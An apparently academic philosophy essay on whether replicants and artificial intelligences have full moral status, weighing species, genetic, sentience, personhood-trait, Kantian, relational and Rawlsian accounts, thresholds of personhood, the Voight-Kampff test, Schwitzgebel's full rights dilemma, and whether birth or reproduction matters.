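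S. Matthew Liao tried to protect nearly all humans without favouring a species. Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, explains and criticises his proposal. For Liao, an organism has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the genes that underlie the ability to act morally, switched on and working together. The organism need not be a moral agent or even have the potential to become one. Almost every newborn has this basis. Liao thinks a turtle lacks it, and a mouse presumably does too. He also accepts any physical basis that does the same job as the genes, so a replicant would qualify whatever its DNA looked like.

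Grau asks readers to imagine a daughter, Betsy, whom radiation has left conscious but permanently incapable of moral agency. Doctors first report that the damage only prevents the relevant genes from having their usual effect, so on Liao's account she still has rights. Months later they discover that they mixed up two children's results and that Betsy is actually missing one of the genes. Nothing about her mind or prospects has changed, yet on that account she may no longer have rights, and something so important should not depend on a distinction that makes no difference to her life.

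The account may also include too much. Liao discusses a cabbage injected with the genes for moral agency, and suggests that it might no longer be a cabbage if the genes were properly integrated. Grau then imagines that this cabbage, and a lawnmower containing equivalent hardware, are damaged so that they can never feel or think. On Liao's account both would outrank a healthy ape. Grau thinks the mistake is to value the genes themselves, when people care about them only for what they normally produce.

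Liao could answer that the genetic basis is only one ground for rights and that Betsy might have them on other grounds. Grau anticipates this and replies that a condition broad enough to cover Betsy might make the genetic one unnecessary. Liao later defended the proposal against these criticisms in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*. The dispute hardly matters for K, who has both moral agency and the basis for it. The proposal would matter more for the replicant whom Wallace stabs minutes after she is made, because she has had no chance to act morally but presumably has the basis for doing so.

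### Sentience

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) cites Jeremy Bentham and Singer for the classic statements of the view that sentience gives a being moral status. The view is appealing because pleasure and pain are obvious ways for a being's life to go well or badly. If nothing can feel good or bad to a being, it is harder to see how that being could matter for its own sake. Newborns and mice have moral status on this view, and so does a replicant if it can feel. Its humanlike nervous system is good evidence that it can.

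Sentience, however, is too broad a basis for full rights, because mice are sentient too. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe that nobody seriously doubts that pigs are sentient, "but it doesn't do them much good". They also don't think that chimpanzees lack the vote because they feel less than humans do. In their view, sentience entitles a being to consideration, but the respect owed to persons depends on something else.

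Singer replies that equality requires giving equal weight to similar interests, but not giving every being the same rights. A mouse's pain matters as much as an equally bad pain in a replicant, but a mouse has no interest in voting. It may also lose less by dying, because it has no plans for the future. Singer's view therefore avoids the absurd conclusion that mice should have all the rights of humans. But interests can be outweighed, whereas full moral status ordinarily rules out killing one being to save several others. An argument for giving replicants that protection must therefore rest on more than sentience.

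### Warren's five traits

Warren approaches personhood by imagining a traveller who meets unknown beings on another planet and has to decide whether they are people. Signs of culture would be good evidence that they are, but a lack of them would not be good evidence against, because people could have outgrown such things or never developed them. The most important traits lie deeper. University of Maryland's *Mary Anne Warren*, a set of course notes, lists all five:

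- consciousness, especially the ability to feel pain
- reasoning, meaning the capacity to solve new and complex problems
- self-motivated activity, relatively independent of genetic or direct external control
- the capacity to communicate on indefinitely many topics
- self-concepts and self-awareness

According to Peped's study notes *Woman's Rights*, a being with all five traits is certainly a person and a being with none is certainly not. Probably no single trait is necessary for personhood.

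K has at least four of Warren's five traits. He feels pain, works out what happened to Rachael, can talk about many subjects and wonders what he is. His self-motivated activity is less certain because the company designed his generation to obey. Removing this trait would probably not let a manufacturer avoid creating persons, because on Warren's account a being with the other four would still have a strong claim to personhood.

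The newborn has far fewer of these traits. It is conscious and can feel pain, but it can't yet reason, converse or think of itself as a self. A mouse also feels pain, finds its own way around and solves simple problems, so it arguably has more of the traits than the newborn. This is the most serious objection to Warren, who argues that only persons have full moral rights. One could reply that killing a newborn is still gravely wrong because its parents love it or someone else would gladly raise it, but this protects the child for the sake of other people and gives no protection to a child nobody wants. Warren also can't easily appeal to what the newborn will become, since she holds that the rights of actual people always override any rights potential people have.

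*Personhood in the Bioethics Literature* raises a different suspicion, that writers choose criteria of personhood to suit the conclusion they already favour. One of its examples is Warren, whose criteria no fetus meets. This is a reason to prefer criteria that nobody chose with replicants in mind, though it doesn't show that any of the criteria are wrong. Warren's criteria have that advantage, and so does an argument by the philosopher William Lycan, who wrote in 1985 that artificial humans could have at least as strong a claim to be called persons as we do. According to Harris, Lycan's paper was mainly about abortion too.

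### Rational autonomy

Immanuel Kant held that a being has dignity because of its rational autonomy, roughly the ability to govern itself by reasons and moral principles. In a passage quoted by Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, he calls this autonomy the ground of the dignity of humans "and of every rational nature". That wording extends dignity beyond the human species, so it could include replicants. The mouse does not qualify, but K seems to, because he reflects on his orders, disobeys them and chooses an end that nobody assigned to him.

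An account that grounds rights in a being's ability to direct its own life explains particularly well what is wrong with slavery. On this account, owning such a being injures it even when the owner is kind. If only suffering mattered, an owner could answer much of the criticism by keeping replicants comfortable.

The newborn is again a problem case, since it cannot govern itself by reasons. John Rawls, the American political philosopher who drew on Kant, replied that the capacity counts even if it is still undeveloped, and children have it. That reply does not cover Betsy, who will never develop it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention that critics, including Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum, found Rawls's treatment of severe intellectual disability inadequate. They also mention Christine Korsgaard, who argues on Kantian grounds that people should treat all sentient animals as ends in themselves.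 Her view would protect Betsy but also the mouse.

### Social relations

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who both write about robots, base moral consideration on how people relate to a being, and think it is a mistake to look for a qualifying property inside it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote Gunkel's description of his alternative as a way of "responding to and taking responsibility for others". This would avoid the need to detect consciousness in unfamiliar beings. On this view, the newborn usually qualifies because its family takes responsibility for it, and a pet mouse may have a claim that a mouse in the wall lacks. K's case is mixed because Joshi relies on him and seems rather fond of him, but also treats him as equipment.

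An obvious objection is that relations can be unjust. Slaveholders related to slaves as owners to property, and that did not reduce what anyone owed the slaves. Gunkel's wording suggests the reply that people ought to take responsibility and often fail to, so their existing attitudes don't determine what they owe. But then there must be a reason people ought to respond to K and not to his car, and the natural reason is something about K, such as his ability to suffer or to direct his life.

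Similarly, *Moral Status* argues that if someone regards an object as sacred, others have a reason to treat it carefully for that person's sake, but the object does not acquire a moral status of its own. Relations are more convincing as an addition to other grounds. Parenthood, for instance, could explain why someone owes more to a particular newborn than to others without implying that an orphan has fewer rights.

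The table shows which of the three beings would have a claim under each account. Sentience would ground a claim to equal consideration of interests, which is less than full rights.

| Ground | Adult replicant | Newborn human | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human species | Unclear; depends on how one defines the species | Yes | No |
| Genetic basis for moral agency | Yes, if its genes or other parts do the same job | Yes, in almost every case | Presumably not |
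| Sentience | Yes, if it can feel | Yes | Yes |
| Warren's five traits | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Rational autonomy | Yes | Only if undeveloped capacities count | No |
| Social relations | Depends on how people relate to it | Usually | Occasionally, as a pet |

Accounts based on what a being can feel or do give an adult replicant at least as strong a claim to full rights as a newborn. Anyone who wants to protect the newborn and exclude the replicant must therefore rely on species or social relations, the two accounts on which the replicant's position is least clear. How much of any property a being needs is a separate problem.

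### Rawls's two moral powers

Replicants appear both to feel and to reason, so we seldom have to choose between sentience and autonomy as the basis for their full rights. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider a case where we do, asking whether an artificial intelligence with no experiences could be a person. They think it could in principle, but they don't believe any present system qualifies, and they expect that one would do so only if its makers deliberately designed it to.

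Their argument starts from Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, which is about how people with deeply different religions and philosophies can live together on fair terms. Rawls wanted a "political" conception of the person that citizens could share without first agreeing about souls, minds or the best way to live. In this conception, a person has two moral powers. One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which involves understanding, applying and acting from fair terms of cooperation. The other is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, which is a view of what makes one's life worthwhile.

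Rawls held that having both powers to a minimum degree is necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society in matters of political justice. Others could not rely on a being to keep fair terms if it had no sense of justice, and it would have no reason to want those terms if it had no ends of its own. The powers also fit the idea that people respect each other by justifying their conduct to each other. A sense of justice enables a being to offer justifications, and having ends gives others reason to justify their actions to it, since those actions can help or hinder its ends.

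Understanding and applying principles look purely intellectual. The difficult part of the sense of justice is acting *from* the principles, since a being might comply with them only while it was convenient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that Rawls needed this distinction because societies are unstable if their members will defect as soon as the balance of power shifts. The commitment therefore has to hold when circumstances change, regardless of how it feels. Training might produce such a commitment in a machine, and researchers could test for it, for example by checking whether the system made the same choices as part of a majority and as part of a minority. As Kant pointed out, humans cannot prove that they act from pure motives either.

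Having a conception of the good does not obviously require feelings either. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe an artist who is devoted to her work and does not care whether it makes her happy. Rawls would accept this as a conception of the good, even though it doesn't refer to pleasant experiences. A machine might similarly aim to acquire knowledge or help the needy, and revise its aims over time. One could object that the machine got those aims from its training rather than choosing them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that upbringing shapes human aims too, and that what matters is being able to revise them.

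The example of the artist doesn't settle whether a being with no feelings could have anything at stake in its aims. The artist can feel satisfaction and disappointment, even if she disregards them, so her case shows only that someone's aims can be about something other than feelings.

### Can anyone wrong a being that feels nothing?

Many people would say that nobody can wrong a machine that has no experiences. On this view, someone can wrong a being only by damaging its interests or disregarding its good. A being has interests only if its existence can go better or worse for it, and that requires experience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar illustrate the objection by comparing the machine with a spreadsheet, which is no better off showing a profit than a loss, however complicated it is.

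Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that the claim that only beings with experiences have interests depends on a disputed theory of welfare. On other theories, a life can go well because someone achieves her aims or gains knowledge, whatever she feels, so a conception of the person that all citizens are supposed to share cannot depend on any one of these theories. The objector may answer that such achievements would not matter to the machine and so could not be good *for it*. This answer draws on a familiar complaint against philosophers who tell people what is good for them regardless of what they care about. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the complaint counts against the objector here, because the objector would be overruling a being that can say for itself what it values.

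Their deeper reply is that, for Rawls, citizens are entitled to rights, income and opportunities as means to ends they have chosen. These claims are not based on welfare, so a more intense desire does not give anyone a larger share. A machine that wanted to do science could use income to buy computing power and could benefit from the freedom to choose its occupation.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also argue against simply adding sentience as a third requirement. Suppose machines with both moral powers have worked alongside humans and kept to fair terms, but the humans then say the machines will get none of the proceeds because they feel nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think nobody could reasonably expect the machines to accept this. The machines might ask how the humans can be so sure about anyone's inner life, and what difference feelings would have made to the work.

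In another example, an upgrade gives one of these machines the faint sentience of a shrimp and changes nothing else. If sentience were the missing requirement, the machine would rise at once from the status of a chair to that of a citizen. Setting a higher minimum would not help much, because it would exclude a machine that fell just below it, even if that machine could suffer considerably. If rights instead increased with sentience, they would create a caste system, in which a human with an unusually weak capacity for pleasure and pain might rank below other humans. Testing citizens' inner lives would also be insulting, and no test would satisfy everyone.

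These arguments are strong against officials who propose to test beings for consciousness before granting them rights, but weaker against the original objection. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar stipulate that their machines have no experiences, so doubts about how anyone could know this don't affect whether such a being can be wronged. The shrimp example is also less decisive than it looks. If experience is what makes success or failure matter to a being, the change from none to some could be important even if it were small. The change seems trivial partly because the new feelings are unrelated to anything the machine is trying to do. A defender of sentience could require that a being be able to care, with feeling, about its own aims.

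The disagreement is clearest with a zombie double of K, which behaves the same way but has no inner life. If it could keep fair terms and revise its own aims, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would have to count it as a person. Someone who thinks only experience can give a being a stake in its own life would say that killing the double takes nothing from it, although there might be excellent practical reasons to give it rights, as there are for companies. Rawls's framework shows how such a being could be a fair partner in cooperation, but it is less clear that this is enough for the being to matter for its own sake.

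### Four responses to artificial persons

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider four responses to the possibility of persons without experiences:

- *Revise* Rawls's conception by adding a sentience requirement, while trying to keep it neutral between philosophies.
- *Reject* it in favour of a conception that openly takes sides about the nature of persons.
- *Extend* it, so that artificial persons become citizens on the same terms as humans.
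- *Rethink* what persons owe one another in a society that contains very different kinds of person.

They think all four are defensible, though revising the conception would spoil the neutrality that made it attractive. One of them had earlier favoured rejecting it, but that would mean giving up a good way of living with disagreement just when disagreement about artificial minds is likely to grow.

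Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer the last response over simply extending human rights, because artificial persons could live so differently. A program might split into many copies and merge again, so it is unclear how many votes it should have. It might survive indefinitely and need electricity rather than food. Rawls assumed that people are vulnerable, roughly equal in power and dependent on one another, and a program that is none of these things may have little reason to cooperate. Humans may also find it impossible to imagine its point of view when they try to work out fair terms. Such beings would still be persons with valid claims, but their claims would differ in content from human ones. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore want researchers to measure progress towards the two moral powers as well as signs of sentience, and want society to decide whether artificial persons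 should exist before anyone creates them.

Replicants fit the third response much better than software does. K has only one body, needs food and can be killed, and humans can easily imagine what he might object to. If replicants have the two moral powers, most existing human rights would suit them with little change. The right to vote might need more thought, because a company that can manufacture adult citizens could make enough of them to outvote everyone else.

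## Where to set the threshold, and what to do when a being may fall on either side

Rawls requires the two moral powers only to a minimum degree, and it is hard to justify any particular minimum. People differ widely in how fair they are, how well they reason and how sensibly they plan their lives. If these abilities give people their rights, it is not obvious why everyone should have equal rights. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, calls this the Singer Problem, because Peter Singer raised it against people who think superior intelligence gives humans a higher status than animals. If humans rank above chimpanzees because they are cleverer, then clever humans seem to rank above dull ones too.

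Singer gives equal weight to similar interests, whoever has them, so he needs no threshold. But anyone who wants all persons to have the same strong protection against being killed or owned must set a level of ability above which differences don't matter. In the 1982 film Blade Runner, police files grade replicants' minds. Roy Batty, who leads a group of runaways, gets an A, and Leon, a loader, gets a C. Without a threshold, Batty might have a stronger right to life than Leon.

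### Points inside a circle

Rawls proposed a solution in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) using what he called a range property. Being inside a circle is one example, because points inside the circle vary in their distance from the centre but are all equally inside it. He thought moral personhood works the same way. The moral powers vary, but everyone who has them above the minimum is equally a moral person. Andersson, in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality* (2022), quotes Rawls's expectation that "the overwhelming majority of mankind" would qualify. That suggests a low minimum, but Rawls never said exactly where it lies.

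The circle shows that people can have equal status despite their unequal abilities, but not why status should depend on being inside the circle rather than on the distance from the centre. Arneson imagines someone claiming that tallness determines moral status and that everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. Being over six feet is a range property too, but if tallness matters so much, the claimant still has to explain why someone who is six foot six doesn't outrank someone who only just qualifies.

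Arneson has two objections to Rawls's threshold. First, its position looks arbitrary, because no particular level of fairness or judgment stands out as the right minimum. Second, even if one did, he sees no reason why differences above it should stop mattering. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, calls the second the variations objection. Andersson lists Jeff McMahan and Shelly Kagan among the other philosophers who press it. They argue that if being a moral person matters only because the underlying abilities matter, then having more of those abilities should matter more.

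Replacing the thin line with a thick one partly answers the first complaint. Beings below the band would definitely not be persons, those above it definitely would be, and those inside it would have indeterminate status. No being would lose all its rights because of a tiny difference in ability. K would be well above the band, while a simpler model that could follow instructions but barely make plans might fall inside it. But the variations objection remains. Arneson cannot say what mistake someone would be making by claiming that the gap between the most perceptive saints and the most brutish villains matters as much as the gap between beings inside the band and those just above it.

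Another solution would be to find an ability that does not come in degrees. For Kant, the ability to set oneself a goal might be one. Arneson replies by imagining a being that sets itself only three goals in its life, one per decade, and each time the goal is to have lunch. It can set goals, but hardly anyone would call it a person. We are impressed by the ability to choose sensible goals at a reasonable pace, and that ability does come in degrees.

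Harry Frankfurt suggested that persons differ from other beings in wanting some of their desires, and not others, to move them to act. Arneson objects by imagining two kinds of deer that are alike except that one kind, when in heat, briefly feels revulsion at its desire to graze. The deer that feel this revulsion meet Frankfurt's condition, but such a passing feeling could hardly make them persons. More generally, abilities that don't vary tend to seem too trivial to ground rights.

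### Reasons to ignore differences above the line

Ian Carter thinks respect supplies the reason Rawls left out. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, Carter (2011) argues that respecting people means treating them as "opaque", paying attention to their outward features as agents without inspecting the abilities underneath. An election official does roughly this when she checks that a voter is old enough but doesn't ask how well the voter understands the economy. In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) adds that a person's status is a social construction, and that society ought to base it on the range property rather than on the varying abilities beneath it.

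This explains rather well what is offensive about K's baseline test. But Carter's reply has a problem at the boundary, because somebody has to know that a being is above the minimum before treating it as opaque, and finding out may require looking inside it. Humans seldom face such an inspection because others presume that they qualify. A newly made replicant would be exposed to inspection unless the law presumed that it qualified too.

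Andersson defends Rawls more narrowly, pointing out that Rawls was writing only about distributive justice, meaning fair terms for people who cooperate in a common enterprise. In that context, it makes sense to ask whether someone has the abilities needed to take part. Andersson also argues that differences above the minimum should not affect anyone's status, because they depend on morally arbitrary factors. This argument suits replicants well, since a designer picked Leon's abilities. But a mouse's abilities are also a matter of luck, and few people conclude that mice are our equals. The appeal to luck can help to explain why differences above a line don't matter, but not where the line should be. Because Andersson's defence covers only distributive justice, it might entitle Leon to a fair share of what he helps to produce without settling whether anyone may kill him.

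Arneson considers the more practical reply that treating people equally may be the safest policy even if they are not really equals, because officials are bad at measuring complicated abilities and are often prejudiced. He doubts that this captures what most people believe, since they don't value equality merely as a useful tool. Equal treatment is still a strong policy for replicants, because the people most eager to examine them would probably be those who profit when they fail.

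### Beings above and below humans

Kagan accepts the variations objection and gives up the idea that all beings above a line have the same status. In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), he argues that moral status rises with a being's mental capacities. A person's pain would count for more than an equally bad pain in a dog, and the dog's for more than a mouse's. He also argues that workable moral rules would use only a few broad levels of status, and that ordinary humans would share one level, so the rules would not rank them against each other.

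A graded view has some advantages for created beings. A replicant with half of K's abilities would have considerable protection instead of none. Manufacturers would also have less to gain from building workers just below a threshold, because making a worker slightly less able would only slightly reduce what they owed it. But they could still lower a worker's status by making it less intelligent, and Leon might rank below Batty unless the two were close enough to share a level.

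A graded view also allows some beings to rank above humans. In the opening text of the 1982 film, the latest replicants are stronger and more agile than the engineers who created them, and at least as intelligent. Strength probably doesn't affect moral status, but a later model that was far better than humans at reasoning, or at understanding what others need, might count for more than a human.

Allen Buchanan assumes that everyone with the capacities needed to be a person has the same moral status. According to *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, he thinks attempts to raise a person's status further would fail because there is no higher category to reach. He favours a Kantian account, on which all beings who can be accountable for their reasons have the high status of persons. A superior being might then be more admirable than we are without having a higher moral status, much as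 a saint's life doesn't count for more than her neighbour's.

*Why is it possible to enhance moral status* takes the opposite view, that beings with a higher moral status than persons are possible and that creating them would be bad. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also argues that Buchanan's reply fails. Douglas discusses the worry that ordinary humans might lose some of their moral protection against harm. If researchers may kill a mouse to save a human, perhaps it could one day be permissible to kill a human to save a being of higher status.

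Our inability to imagine a higher status is weak evidence that there isn't one. Schwitzgebel describes an artificial intelligence whose achievements are as far beyond us as cryptocurrency is beyond a sea turtle, and leaves open whether we should give way to it in an emergency. Buchanan's appeal to accountability is a better argument, because it gives a reason for status to stop rising. But accountability seems to come in degrees too. Adults hold a ten-year-old responsible for some things and not for others, so Arneson could repeat his objection. Neither side gives a reason to rank replicants below humans if their minds are equally capable, so the dispute affects only replicants whose minds are less or more capable than ours.

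### The Voight-Kampff test

A threshold has little practical use unless someone can tell which beings are above it. In Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the basis for the 1982 film, police use the Voigt-Kampff empathy test (spelled "Voight-Kampff" in the film) to identify androids, the novel's equivalent of replicants. The examiner describes short scenes, many of them about harm to animals. In one, somebody gives the subject a calfskin wallet. Instruments record blushing and small movements of the eye muscles, and in the film they also track the pupil. The examiner gives more weight to the involuntary reaction and its speed than to the answer, because a clever android that knows the right answer still cannot blush at will.

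The test therefore measures quick bodily reactions to certain stories. The examiner infers from these reactions whether the subject has empathy, then whether it is human, and finally whether the police may kill it, and each inference can be wrong.

A person's reactions depend on her upbringing as well as on empathy. Most animals in the novel's world have died out and people treasure the rest, so a calfskin wallet shocks them. Many readers own something similar and would probably score badly. Someone taking a drug that dulls the body's responses might also score badly, whatever she felt.

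In Dick's novel, Deckard's superior tells him that some psychiatrists believe a small group of human patients, whose illness has flattened their emotions, would fail the test. The police would take them for androids and might discover the mistake only after killing them. The company that makes the androids tries to exploit this by presenting Rachael as a human who reacts unusually because she grew up on a spaceship. Deckard almost believes it, but then he remarks that his briefcase is made of babies' skin, and her reaction comes a fraction too late. In the film he needs more than a hundred questions to identify her, instead of the usual twenty or thirty. Her reactions differ from a human's only in degree, so the examiner has to decide how long a delay counts as failing.

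Failing the test doesn't prove that a being lacks the capacity for empathy. A capacity is what a being can do in suitable conditions, so a sleeping pianist still has the capacity to play. Replicants in the 1982 film have adult bodies but are at most four years old. According to the police, their designers expected them to develop emotions of their own after a few years, and limited their lifespan for that reason. The test may therefore detect inexperience rather than incapacity. At the end of the film, Batty saves the life of Deckard, who has been hunting him, which is hard to explain if Batty has no empathy.

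A being can also show signs of a capacity it lacks. Schwitzgebel imagines a shopping-centre robot, built from existing technologies, that cowers and begs for help when attacked. He thinks experts would largely agree that it felt nothing, although some shoppers would disagree.

But perhaps a capacity counts only if its possessor could come to use it during its own life. Arneson imagines a mouse with unused humanlike reasoning in one half of its brain and an unshakeable desire to behave only as mice do. He doubts that it would have human status. The mouse would fail this condition, whereas Batty would meet it.

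Even a perfect empathy test would measure full moral status only if empathy were necessary for it. Arneson wonders whether people value humanity partly for its sympathy and friendliness, and mentions science-fiction villains who are brilliant but purely predatory. Yet a human who felt no empathy would keep the right not to be killed. The police in the novel apply this standard to themselves. Phil Resch, another bounty hunter, enjoys killing androids, and the test classifies him as human. The test is fairly good at identifying who came from a factory, but that doesn't determine who has rights.

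### When a being might or might not be a person

Sometimes nobody will have even a fairly good test. Schwitzgebel calls the resulting cases debatable personhood: the being may be fully a person or may be no more conscious than a toaster, and people don't know enough to rule out either. A community with a better theory of consciousness might have no doubt about the same being. Cases inside Arneson's band are different, because someone could know everything about such a being and still be unsure what to call it.

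People could also agree that a being is conscious but disagree about whether it is a person. Humans seem to exceed other animals in their range of pleasure and suffering, in rational thought, and in activities such as friendship and art, so no one has had to decide which of these matters most. But an artificial being might have one without the others. Schwitzgebel doubts that philosophers would settle the question within a century.

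The first kind of doubt is less serious for K, whose humanlike body is good evidence that he is conscious. It fits Joi, his hologram companion, much better. The second kind could arise for replicants if a company built workers that could reason well but felt almost nothing.

Schwitzgebel calls the resulting choice the full rights dilemma. If people deny full rights to such beings and are wrong, they may enslave and kill persons, possibly in huge numbers. If they grant full rights and are wrong, they may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice. He illustrates this with a fire in which a rescuer can save either five humans in one room or six robots in another. Suppose there is a 15% chance that all the robots are persons and an 85% chance that none is. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure such a chance. The table shows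 how many persons would die with six robots and with a hundred.

| Rescuer's choice | Deaths if the robots are persons (15%) | Deaths if they are not (85%) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 5 humans, lose 6 robots | 6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Save 6 robots, lose 5 humans | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Save 5 humans, lose 100 robots | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Save 100 robots, lose 5 humans | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When a rescuer must choose between five humans and six robots, wrongly treating the robots as persons means that five humans die for nothing. Wrongly treating them as objects means that six persons die instead of five. With a hundred robots, the second mistake causes ninety-five more deaths than necessary. A rescuer who wanted to minimise expected deaths would save the humans if there were up to 33 robots and the robots if there were 34 or more, even though the robots would probably still be mere machines.

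Granting rights looks especially dangerous in a fire, because humans die if the rescuer is wrong. For an owner, denying rights is the worse mistake, since keeping a person as property is slavery, while freeing a being that is not a person means losing its labour. Schwitzgebel describes a similar case in which an owner deletes an artificial intelligence to save ten dollars a month and spends the money on a Disney subscription. He compares deleting an AI that has a 15% chance of being a person to rolling a die for the sake of some films, when somebody nearby dies if it lands on one.

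### Weighting, precaution and not making them

One remedy is to give each being rights in proportion to the chance that it is a person. Robots with a 15% chance would each get 15% of a vote, and rescuers would follow the calculation in the table. Schwitzgebel finds this unsatisfactory because the robots would be second-class citizens if they are persons, and if they are not, large numbers of them could still outweigh humans in an emergency and swing elections. Weighting is easier to defend for a single rescue, where somebody has to choose, than as a permanent status. It is also unclear what 15% of a right not to be owned would be, since a replicant that had to work for its owner every day except Sunday would still be a slave.

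Precautionary rules do not require people to wait for proof that a being is sentient. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), proposes taking precautions whenever the evidence supports a realistic possibility of sentience, without asking anyone to estimate the probability numerically. The precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and he wants panels of ordinary citizens to help decide what is proportionate. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023), argue that a being deserves some moral consideration if its chance of being sentient is more than negligible, and suggest one in a thousand as a possible cut-off.

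That cut-off can also be criticized as arbitrary, but less depends on it because a being just above it gets a little consideration rather than the full rights of a human. For the same reason, these rules do not resolve Schwitzgebel's dilemma. Under them, Wallace was wrong to stab a newly made replicant, but he might be permitted to own replicants if he treated them gently, as people do with dogs.

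Someone could extend precaution to personhood by asking how much harm each right would do if the being turned out not to be a person. A ban on owning or killing beings that may be persons would cost their makers some profit. Giving them the vote is riskier if a manufacturer can produce voters, and so is a right to equal treatment in every rescue. This approach would grant some rights early and delay others. Schwitzgebel could fairly object that persons would still have less than they deserve while they waited, although the ban on ownership would at least keep them from being slaves.

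Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend not making beings of debatable personhood. Under their Design Policy of the Excluded Middle, developers would create only artificial intelligences that are clearly not persons, or ones that clearly are and that people then treat as persons. Schwitzgebel admits that this could rule out valuable technology for a long time and that companies and governments would be unlikely to coordinate on it. It could also prevent the existence of beings who would have had wonderful lives. Testing a powerful system in a simulated world before release seems prudent, but if the system is a person, the test involves deceiving her and invading her privacy. This problem would remain even if developers were certain that the system was a person. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humanlike*, still recommends minimising the creation of systems whose personhood is debatable, but expects people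 to create some that might deserve humanlike rights within the next five to thirty years.

The policy would permit a replicant that clearly had a mind like K's, provided that its makers gave it full rights, which would defeat Wallace's purpose in building it. The policy would rule out simplified models whose status nobody could determine. It also comes too late for beings that already exist, and it relies on makers deciding how many more there will be, which they could no longer do if the beings had children.

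## What the ability to reproduce changes

Once created beings have children, their makers no longer control how many of them exist. Several characters in *Blade Runner 2049* expect that humans would also have to accept replicants as equals. According to *Reproduction in Blade Runner 2049*, the film treats the ability to bear children, rather than the mind, as what makes someone human, because its replicants already think and feel as we do and reproduction is all that separates them from humans. As a claim about rights, this would be true only if all beings that can reproduce, and no others, had full rights.

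### Infertile humans and fertile bacteria

Fertility isn't necessary for full moral status. Young children, people past menopause, and people who were born without a womb or lost one to surgery all have full moral status, although they cannot reproduce.

Personhood could instead depend on the kind of being someone is. An infertile woman still belongs to a kind that normally reproduces, and perhaps that is enough for personhood. This would explain why the rebels think one birth matters to all of them, since it suggests that replicants are such a kind too. But this view gives the wrong answer if a whole kind becomes infertile. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), no human baby has been born for about twenty-five years, yet readers are not tempted to think that anyone may now own the ageing survivors.

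Reproduction isn't sufficient for full rights either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) describes it as the one property that separates biological processes from most other physical ones. Bacteria reproduce, so if reproduction were enough, they would have full rights and disinfecting a kitchen would be a grave wrong. In a 2021 article in *Film and Philosophy*, Thorsten Botz-Bornstein interprets the film's "miracle" as inorganic life becoming organic. Even if that is what happened to Rachael, it gives her something in common with every living thing, and most living things have no rights.

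Reproduction might count toward moral status only in beings with humanlike minds. This would exclude bacteria, but it is hard to see what reproduction would then add. A man who has a vasectomy keeps the same mind and the same rights. Similarly, if two replicants differed only in fertility, an owner who freed only the fertile one would have to explain why being fertile gave her a stronger claim not to be owned.

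### Born or made

K's principle is about being born, which is different from being able to give birth. A rule based on birth would free only Rachael's daughter, because Rachael herself was not born. A rule based on fertility would free Rachael, who gave birth, but it would free her daughter only if she can have children, which nobody knows.

The philosopher Fiona Woollard rejects both rules in "The 'Miracle' of Replicant Reproduction", a chapter of Shanahan and Smart's collection on the film. She argues that whether anyone may treat replicants as mere products depends on whether they are persons, not on whether they were born. She argues that manufactured replicants have the characteristics that the philosophical literature attributes to persons, and concludes that nobody can justly own them.

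This seems right about K, but it depends on which characteristics make someone a person. If they are abilities such as reasoning and self-awareness, a newly made replicant oddly has a much stronger claim to personhood than a replicant's newborn child. K could presumably talk and reason on the day the company made him, while Ana Stelline could do neither on the day she was born. Philosophers who rely on such abilities would need another reason to protect her, as they do for human newborns.

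In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky turn the irrelevance of birth into a general principle. Under their Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in how they came to exist (their ontogeny). A companion principle applies the same rule to differences in substrate, the material a mind runs on. Both principles apply only to beings that already match in function and conscious experience, so neither implies that a computer could be conscious.

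Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend the ontogeny principle by noting that people already accept it for humans. Many societies once ranked people by bloodline or caste, but few people now think that in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or the selection of sperm and eggs lowers a child's status. Even opponents of human cloning generally agree that a cloned baby would count as much as any other. In *Pursuit*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu recalls that before the first IVF birth in 1978, people feared "test tube" babies would face teasing and low social standing, but this didn't happen. Savulescu coined the word "clonism" for treating clones worse than other people, as in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, where society raises clones for their organs.

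Origins can still affect moral status indirectly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a procedure that causes a fetus to develop without a brain. The child would differ in status from most children because it had no mind, but would have the same status as a child who developed that way naturally.

The examples of IVF and cloning, however, show only that the manner of conception doesn't matter. Those children are all born, so K could accept the point and still insist that birth matters. An artificial womb would be a better test. Suppose a couple took home a healthy baby who had spent nine months in one. It is hard to believe that her right to life would be weaker than other people's, and if it would be just as strong, birth in the ordinary sense doesn't matter either. She would still differ from K in having a childhood.

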